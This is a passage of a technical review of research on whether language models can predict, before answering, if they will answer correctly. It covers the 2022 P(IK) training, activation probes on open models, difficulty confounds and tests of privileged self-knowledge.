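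Kapoor and colleagues report the prompting results only in charts. When they added Llama 3 to the comparison, ECE did not improve as the models became more accurate at open-ended questions, and AUROC improved only slightly. Even the best prompted model had a lower AUROC than Llama 2 7B, the weakest trained model. A user study with Mistral 7B Instruct suggests a possible reason. Without training, most of the model's confidence values fell in a narrow range, much like the 2022 values near 50%, and gave people little help in deciding when to trust an answer.

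Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked nearly as well as training on 20,000. The probe beat prompting on multiple-choice questions, but open-ended answers required changing the model's weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers and made some errors. On five MMLU subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human estimates by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

The training data contained no programming, so Kapoor and colleagues used 62 easy coding problems to test whether the skill carries over.

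| Model | Problems solved | ECE, prompted | ECE, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

Training improved AUROC for all three models but calibration for only one. The figures are rough because there were so few problems, and Llama's AUROC depends on just two correct answers.

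A post on the Nous Research forum, *Do Language Models know what they know?*, describes a similar attempt with a tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4. Training on about 20,000 examples produced preliminary results that were not substantially better than those of simpler methods. The post gives too little detail to explain the difference.

Both Kapoor and colleagues and the 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues found poor calibration without examples from the task, although Kapoor and colleagues present their findings as a contrast to the earlier paper. Kadavath and colleagues' remedy was to put 20 graded answers in the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues used graded answers for training instead, and did not test the same models with 20 of them in the prompt. The main disagreement is about AUROC, which was weak for prompted open models, whereas the fixed prompt of 2022 already separated right answers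 from wrong ones. However, the 2022 prompt included six worked examples, while the open models were given none.

It is also unclear whether models need to learn this skill or only need help using it. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) tested base versions of Qwen3 4B and Llama 3 8B on a related task, predicting how another model would score their open-ended responses. The base models could largely do this before any targeted training, and training on 160 examples improved their calibration. Scores from another model are not the same as correctness, and the paper reports only one training run per condition. But the result from Kapoor and colleagues also fits the idea that models only need help using the skill, since 1,000 graded answers are far too few to teach a model the facts it needs to judge questions across all of MMLU.

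## Can open models predict which questions they will answer correctly?

Before an open model starts answering, a small probe can predict fairly well from the model's internal activations whether the answer will be right. Asking the model whether it knows the answer works badly for most of the models tested. As in 2022, the predictions carry over to some new kinds of question and fail on others. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 training procedure on an open model, and there is little sign so far that larger open models predict better.

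### How the 2022 models learned P(IK)

P(True) concerns a particular answer, whereas P(IK) depends only on the question. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict it in four steps:

1. The model answers a question 30 times at a temperature of 1. On most tasks the prompt includes ten worked examples, which keep the answers in a form that a program can grade.
2. The program grades the answers. Suppose that 20 are right and 10 are wrong.
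3. The training data then contain 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know".
4. The team adds a new output to the model, which gives a probability at the last token of the question. They train the output and the whole model together to predict the labels.

If $p$ is the model's P(IK) for this question, the average loss over the 30 copies is

$$-\tfrac{20}{30}\ln p - \tfrac{10}{30}\ln(1-p).$$

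The loss is 0.693 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.838 at $p = 0.9$. It is lowest, at 0.637, when $p = 2/3$, the share of right answers, so the training rewards a model for predicting its own success rate.

The scoring is cruder than the training because, for AUROC and the Brier score, a question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers are right. The question above therefore counts as 1, so even a perfect prediction of 0.67 adds 0.11 to the Brier score.

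A high P(IK) does not always mean that the model knows something. The researcher Owain Evans suggested the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers at random will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be high even if it doesn't know which numbers are composite.

### From trivia to other tasks

In the main 2022 test, the 52B model was trained only on TriviaQA. In a second version, it was trained on four tasks: TriviaQA, arithmetic, Lambada (filling in the last word of a passage) and writing Python functions. Neither version included GSM8K's word problems in the training data.

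| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Calibration can fail badly on a new task, as it did on Lambada. After training on trivia alone, the model gave nearly every Lambada passage a low P(IK), including many that it could complete. Its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Training on Lambada itself fixed the miscalibration.

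On GSM8K, more varied training improved calibration but shifted the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident. The Brier scores for GSM8K make the model's predictions look better than they are, because the model failed most of the problems.

Larger models were better at predicting which questions they would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, the largest models had a lower calibration error than the smallest. Among models trained only on trivia, AUROC rose with size on arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions. Kadavath and colleagues published these trends as charts, and tested only the 52B model on GSM8K.

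P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt, although the training questions came without reference material. The 52B model gave a P(IK) of 18% for the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" When the prompt began with a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, P(IK) rose to 78%. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones.

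A test with hints for GSM8K problems suggests that P(IK) doesn't rise just because the prompt contains more text. P(IK) rose as the prompt included more of a correct solution. It rose less for hints that led to a wrong answer, and it fell when the hint belonged to a different problem. These tests show that P(IK) moves in the right direction, but they don't show whether a given value, such as 78% with the article in the prompt, is accurate.

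### What the open-model tests change

In most tests on open models, researchers either train a small probe on the frozen model's activations at the end of the question or, without any training, ask the model whether it knows the answer. The name P(IK) is now also used for the first approach, as in *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), which applies it to a small classifier on a frozen model that answers questions about images.

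| | 2022 procedure | Typical probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the training changes | the whole model and a new output | only the probe | nothing |
| What it learns to predict | share of 30 sampled answers that are right | whether the most likely answer is right | nothing |

A probe can use only information already present in the activations in a form it can decode, whereas retraining the whole model can make the earlier layers compute something new. A weak probe result therefore does not refute the 2022 claim that models can *learn* to predict their success. But if a probe predicts success well, it shows that the information was there before anyone trained the model to provide it, which the 2022 results could not show.

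A weak result from prompting the model is even less relevant to the claim, because it shows that the prompt does not elicit the model's knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect their new output to work without training either. They tried training a model to give its chance of success as text, from 0% to 100%, but dropped the idea after seeing no major gains in early experiments.

The difference in targets also matters. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. Its most likely answer is right, so a typical probe learns to classify the question as known, even though most sampled answers are wrong.

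*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) compares the two targets on five tuned models with fewer than about 9B parameters. One set of probes learned from a single answer and the other from the share of wrong answers among ten samples, which is close to the 2022 target. Training on the share of wrong answers raised AUROC from 0.601 to 0.655 for Llama 2 7B on HotpotQA. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension set, it raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.780 for Gemma 4 E2B but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5 9B.

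The design of the probe made an even larger difference. A probe that learned which words of the prompt to weight most heavily scored up to 0.23 higher than one that averaged over all the words. Some weak results on open models may therefore be due to the probe rather than the model.

### Probes against asking

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of these methods. It covers base and tuned versions of Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral, a mixture of experts with 46.7B parameters.

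The experiments measured two kinds of confidence. For a score like P(True), the probability a model gives that an answer is correct, the models judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, half of them true and half made false by swapping in a wrong name or place. For P(IK), the probability a model gives that it knows the answer, the models were shown PopQA questions without answers. They got most of these questions wrong.

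For P(IK), the five methods were:

- a probe with three layers, trained on 11,000 questions to predict whether the model's most likely answer would be right
- the average log-probability of the words in the question, which measures how unusual the question is to the model
- stated confidence, where the model rates on a scale from 1 to 10 how sure it is that it can answer
- the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the model knows the answer
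- the agreement among ten sampled answers.

The first four also work on statements, with small changes. The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of selected items that are positive (for example, questions the model gets right), and recall is the share of all positive items that are selected. AUPRC averages precision over different levels of recall. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores the share of positive items in the data.

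The probes scored between 0.87 and 0.96 on the statements, where guessing gives 0.5. They beat the statement's log-probability by 0.3 on average. Among the other methods, only the tuned Mistral 7B's stated confidence came close to the probe.

Predicting success from the question alone was harder. The table shows the precision of P(IK) at a threshold low enough to include half of the questions the model answers correctly.

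| Model | Probe | "Yes" token | Question's log-probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 31% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 27% | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 48% | 40% | 18% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 27% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Mixtral | 29% | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Mixtral Instruct | 37% | 22% | 21% | 21% |

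The table leaves out the base version of Falcon 40B because its published figures repeat those for the statements, probably by mistake.

Stated confidence gave almost the same precision at every threshold, so its column is roughly the baseline for an uninformative score. The probe's precision was about two to four times as high. The "Yes" token was useful only for Falcon 40B Instruct. Agreement among sampled answers, which is not in the table, also did little better than chance for most models.

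The prompt and the scoring may both have put the "Yes" token at a disadvantage. The prompt offered "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" without any worked examples, and Mahaut and colleagues used the raw probability of "Yes" without renormalising over the three options. Renormalising alone clearly raised AUROC in the true/false tests by Srey and colleagues.

The team also had Mixtral Instruct reword each statement and question, and kept about eight rewordings of each. For example, "What is George Rankin's occupation?" became "What does George Rankin do for a living?" Overall scores hardly changed. The largest effect was on the P(IK) probe for Mistral 7B, where AUPRC had a standard deviation of about 0.03 across different sets of rewordings.

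Confidence in individual facts was much less stable. The probe's score for some statements, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 across rewordings. The average quality of the ranking stays about the same because rewording raises some scores and lowers others. But a user who asks a single question could get a very different confidence score by phrasing it differently.

### Trivia probes on new kinds of question

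Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a probe trained on trivia works elsewhere, much as the 2022 team did with a retrained model. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They record the activations $h$ at the last token of each question and average them separately over the questions that the model gets right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$). The score of a new question is its position along the line between the two averages:

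$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the averages. The score is not a probability, so the study measures AUROC and does not test calibration.

The table shows AUROC after training on TriviaQA alone. The new questions covered which country a city is in, when a famous person was born, which country won an Olympic event, simple arithmetic, and GSM8K problems. The last row repeats the 2022 figures for similar tasks.

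| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
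| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| Anthropic 52B, retrained | 0.864 | – | – | – | 0.928 | 0.624 |

The pattern closely matches the 2022 results. After training on trivia, the open models predict their success on simple arithmetic well, but on word problems they do barely better than chance. The 52B model from 2022 scored higher on all three shared tasks, but it was retrained in full, and the questions and the definition of a known question were different, so the comparison can't show that it had more self-knowledge.

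A probe trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the activations do contain some information about whether the model will answer word problems correctly. That information seems to lie in a different direction from the one that predicts success on trivia. This would also explain why the 2022 model improved on new tasks when it was trained on more kinds of questions.

The probe needed only about 160 training questions to give robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. The signal was weak in the early layers and stopped improving around the middle of the network. Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions without being prompted to, and the probe gave those questions especially low scores.

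Asking the models to state their chance of success was usually less informative than using a probe. A notable exception was Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, higher than its probe's. For Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence was no better than chance on four of the six tests.

Even among factual questions, how well a probe transfers from one question set to another depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes on each of three question sets and tested them on the other two. The probes on Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of their advantage over always predicting the more common outcome, while those on Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B lost all of theirs.

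### Predicting whether code will work

Programming gives a cleaner test, because running the code can check the answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3 4B Instruct on 444 programming problems, and it solved about 40% at the first attempt. A linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt predicted which problems the model would solve, with a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits of the data.

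Harder problems tend to have longer descriptions, so the probe could have been measuring length. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. Di Cicco then used a straight-line fit to predict each of the 2,560 activation values from prompt length, and subtracted the predictions. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.842.

The 52B model also had an AUROC of 0.881 on Python functions after training on them, but the tasks are too different for the match to mean much. The 444 problems range from easy to hard, which makes success easier to predict than it would be among problems of similar difficulty. Di Cicco tested only one model and did not test the probe on other kinds of task.

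Probes usually predict correctness better after the model has answered than before. *HARISSA* (2026) reports this for a model's activations. Miftakhova and Zaytsev found that the best methods applied after the answer beat the best applied before it by an average of about 4% of AUROC on SQuAD and 7% on HotpotQA. P(IK) is still useful when answering takes a lot of compute, since a system can use it to decide, before answering, whether to look something up or use another model.

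### Model size and instruction tuning

The 2022 paper found that larger models predicted better on new tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues report the strongest and most consistent signal in their largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. Its advantage is small, with an average AUROC of 0.75 over the six tests, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the other five models. The study lists the 8B Llama without the "Instruct" label, so the two Llama models probably differ in tuning as well as size.

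*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) comes closest to a size comparison on Pythia. Its probe predicts what share of questions about a subject, such as Napoleon, the model will answer correctly, using only the model's activations for the name in the phrase "This document describes Napoleon". The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy for names not used to train the probe.

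| Model | Probe | Wikipedia page views |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.26 |

In both families, the larger model's success is slightly harder to predict. This is weak evidence against a size trend, because each family has only two sizes, and the larger is less than twice the smaller. Accuracy was also measured on only about five questions per name, so chance alone keeps the correlations well below 1. The probe did respond to changes in knowledge. Its scores for certain entities rose when Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about them.

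Kazei likewise found little effect of size within one family. On PopQA, a probe on Qwen3 1.7B beat the best predictor based on the question's text by 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, and a probe on Qwen3 4B beat it by 5.8. For Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Qwen3 4B, the margin was 24.9 points.

Kazei suspects that tuning explains the difference. One stage of Meta's tuning taught Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. If Kazei is right, tuning can strengthen a model's ability to predict its own success even though it usually harms calibration. But the study included only tuned models, so it cannot show whether the base version of Llama had the same signal.

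In direct comparisons, tuning had no large effect on how well probes worked. Mahaut and colleagues found that the probe's precision was about twice that of an uninformative score for both the base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B, and slightly less than twice for both versions of Mixtral. Tuning seems to matter more when the model has to express its uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) tested whether models can identify questions that have no known answer, which is related to P(IK) but not the same. Larger models did better, and the tuned Vicuna 13B beat the base LLaMA 65B.

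A proper test of the size trend would require training the same probe on all eight Pythia models or all four OLMo 2 models to predict, for each question, the share of a model's many sampled answers that are right. The questions would need to be open-ended, because the small models can't answer multiple-choice questions by letter, and enough of them would need to be easy that even the smallest model gets some right.

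## Is that prediction knowledge of oneself or a guess at how hard the question is?

The prediction seems to be mostly a guess at how hard the question is. Other models, and sometimes simple text classifiers, can predict a model's success about as well as the model itself. But on factual questions that only one of two models gets right, a model's own activations predict its success slightly better than the other model's do. This advantage is the best evidence that the prediction includes some self-knowledge. The same test found no advantage in mathematics.

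### What a guess at difficulty can achieve

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and a model correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. A predictor that gives 0.90 to every easy question and 0.20 to every hard one is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.85, close to the 0.864 that Anthropic's 52B model reached on trivia in 2022. To do this, the predictor only has to tell easy questions from hard ones.

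Kadavath and colleagues raised this problem, but their other results do not settle it. P(IK) rose when the prompt included an article with the answer, but such an article makes the question easier for any model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues argue that their trivia probes reflect more than the quirks of one dataset, because the probes also worked on other factual questions. That is a fair argument against quirks, but the probes could still be responding to obscure names, which make questions hard in every dataset.

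A predictor can also learn a model's track record, for example that it does well on geography and badly on sport. This information is specific to the model, but anyone with its graded answers could learn it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore sets a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged access to its own state only if it does better than another model with the same outside information.

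### Controls for topic, question type and length

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts whether Llama 3 8B Instruct will answer correctly. They used sBERT, a model with only 22.7M parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trained a classifier to make the prediction from those numbers. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of a probe on Llama's own activations. "New topics" means that the training and test questions cover different topics.

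| Questions | sBERT | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | 0.826 | 0.888 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Mintaka (short facts) | 0.667 | 0.771 |
| Mintaka, new topics, no two-option questions | 0.616 | 0.728 |
| Explain (longer answers) | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 |

sBERT did almost as well as the probe on the original ParaRel questions, because Llama's accuracy varied so much between topics that identifying the topic was nearly enough to predict whether it would answer correctly. Both did worse on new topics, but the probe still scored 0.07 to 0.13 higher across the three datasets. Seo and colleagues attribute this remaining gap to self-awareness. That is probably too generous, since Llama may represent a name as obscure when sBERT does not, and obscure names are hard for every model.

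Length and wording matter more for some models than for others. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with predictors that used only a problem's length or its words. For Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B on mathematics, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.64 for words and 0.61 for length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 1.5B, length did better than the probe (0.73 against 0.68).

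They also used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. The probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with these ratings, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate, so the activations represent how hard students find a problem more clearly than how hard the model will find it. For GPT-OSS 20B, the probe still predicted success better than the student ratings did. It was therefore detecting more than human difficulty, but it may have been detecting what is hard for language models in general.

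### The two 12B models of 2022

To separate self-knowledge from question difficulty, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. One was pretrained on a high-quality dataset four times, and the other on the same dataset once, mixed with a larger set of lower-quality web pages. They trained each model to predict P(IK) on trivia, then looked at the test questions that only one of the two answered correctly.

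| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave higher values to the questions it had answered correctly itself. If both had predicted only shared difficulty, they would have rated the same set of questions higher. The differences of 0.055 and 0.068 are unlikely to be due to chance, because they would be more than two standard errors even if every prediction were 0 or 1, the case in which the averages are noisiest.

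But the effect is small. The paper does not report the spread of the predictions, but if they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a difference of 0.06 would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.56. The result also does not show privileged access, because each model had trained on its own graded answers and could have learned its track record from them.

A second experiment dealt with this by training both models on the same graded answers. The table shows the AUROC of the resulting predictions.

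| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Starting from the matching model raised the score by 0.026 on B's answers but made no difference on A's (0.000). B may be the better predictor in general, which would raise its score on both models' answers. Averaging the two differences cancels out that advantage if it is the same size on both, and leaves the matching model ahead by 0.013.

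These experiments therefore give reasonable evidence that P(IK) reflects something specific to the model, but very weak evidence that the model has privileged access to it. They cover one pair of models, and the paper gives no error bars.

### One open model judging another

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether open models could learn to judge each other's answers. Mistral 7B separated Llama 2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than Llama 2 7B did. Classifiers using general-purpose sentence embeddings, including sBERT's, did about as well as probes on the models themselves. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned estimates are probably not specific to the model that produced the answers.

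They also replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that the model could learn only from the questions. This model did about as well as a probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Question content therefore explains part of the performance, and the rest depends on judging the answer.

That makes the comparison between Mistral and Llama hard to interpret, because a stronger model can judge better simply by knowing the right answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without the answer in view, using LoRA to train each one on about 10,000 graded responses to MMLU questions. Qwen2.5 72B predicted Llama 3 70B's success much better than Llama did when the answers were visible (AUROC 0.875 against 0.788), but the two were nearly equal when the answers were hidden (0.753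 against 0.747).

The next table shows the two-way average for their hidden-answer results and for the 2022 experiment. Each figure is a model's AUROC at predicting its own success minus the other model's AUROC at predicting that same success.

| Models X and Y | X's success | Y's success | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's A and B, 12B | 0.000 | +0.026 | +0.013 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B | -0.006 | +0.031 | +0.013 |
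| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | +0.025 | -0.007 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B | -0.032 | +0.042 | +0.005 |

All four averages are positive but tiny. The open models' AUROCs come from about 3,500 test questions, which gives each a standard error of about 0.01, so the advantages could be noise. Xiao, Patil and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They also found that a predictor trained on eight models' records was about 2 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on the target model's records, even with the answers hidden. Other models' records can help only if models tend to find the same questions hard.

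### Questions on which models disagree

Testing on all questions can hide a probe's advantage in predicting its own model's success. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found in *Masked by Consensus* that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on one model can therefore predict another's success quite well by predicting its own model's success.

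They trained the probes on all the questions, without the answers, and also scored them separately on the disputed questions, which only one of the two models got right. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was for a probe on the model itself than for the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

| Tuned model | TriviaQA, all | TriviaQA, disputed | HotpotQA, disputed | MATH, disputed |
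|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | -0.011 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | -0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | -0.004 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | -0.010 |
| Qwen3 32B | -0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | -0.009 |

The advantages on the disputed factual questions were all statistically significant. They were near zero in the early layers and grew from roughly a third of the way through the network, which fits the idea that they come from retrieving a memory. Whether a model remembers a fact depends on its own training, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

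But the prediction is still poor. Ashuach and colleagues also report each advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so the underlying AUROCs can be calculated. On disputed TriviaQA questions, they are only about 0.49 to 0.57 for probes on the model itself, or 0.53 to 0.61 when each probe uses its best layer. Part of the advantage may also come from wrong predictions by the other model's probe, since any sign that the other model will succeed leads to the wrong prediction on these questions. Even so, this would mean that activations carry information specific to their own model's success.

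### Predicting other kinds of behaviour

Tests of introspection have found larger self-advantages on simpler tasks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict features of their own output, such as its second character. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage.

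The advantage disappeared when the models predicted whether a user's hints or doubts would sway them. GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%). Correctness may be hard to predict for a different reason. A model that can work out its answer internally can also find that answer's second character, but having the answer is not enough to determine whether it is true.

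Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself best because similar models predict each other better and a model is most similar to itself. They compared 21 open models' answers about grammar and word choice with the probabilities the models gave to the same sentences and words. After they allowed for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched another model's. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not train the models to predict themselves, so the two results do not directly conflict.

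Studies from 2026 are also divided. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped outside predictors more than explanations from other model families did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about each other's behaviour as well as their own, and found that neither had an advantage on claims about its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behaviour from their past records better than those models predicted their own from the same records (correlation 0.28 against 0.19).

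### A cleaner test on an open suite

Comparing models from one open suite, instead of different families, would allow a more controlled test:

1. Choose two models trained on the same data, such as Pythia 6.9B and 12B, or two checkpoints of one model.
2. Ask both the same open-ended factual questions 30 times. Count a question as disputed if one model is right at least 20 times and the other at most 10 times, which leaves out most differences due to chance.
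3. Train probes on each model's activations to predict each model's success, making four probes in all.
4. Score the probes only on disputed questions that they did not train on, and average the self-advantage over both directions.

The possible explanations predict different AUROCs:

| What the prediction relies on | Probe on the model itself | Probe on the other model |
|---|---|---|
| shared difficulty only | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
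| the model's track record | above 0.5 | about the same |
| privileged access | above 0.5 | lower |

Comparing models of neighbouring sizes doesn't completely remove the effect of question difficulty. The larger model will be the correct one on most questions where only one is right, and these may be harder than the ones that only the smaller model gets right. Two models of the same size with different random starting weights would avoid this, and Song and colleagues used such variants of OLMo 2 at 7B and 13B. An advantage of comparing checkpoints is that researchers can look up what the model was trained on between them. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found that the signal of knowing a fact requires a minimum model size, appears early in training and soon stops growing. Very small models and very early checkpoints may therefore be unsuitable, but many later checkpoints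 should be usable.

Nobody appears to have published this test on neighbouring sizes or checkpoints of one suite. Ashuach and colleagues scored disputed questions but compared different families, and Song and colleagues compared near-identical OLMo 2 models but did not ask about correctness. Xiao, Patil and colleagues compared Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, with the answers visible and all questions included. The 27B model best predicted the success of all three models. Its accuracy in predicting the 4B model's success was 83.1%, compared with 68.7% when the 4B model predicted its own.
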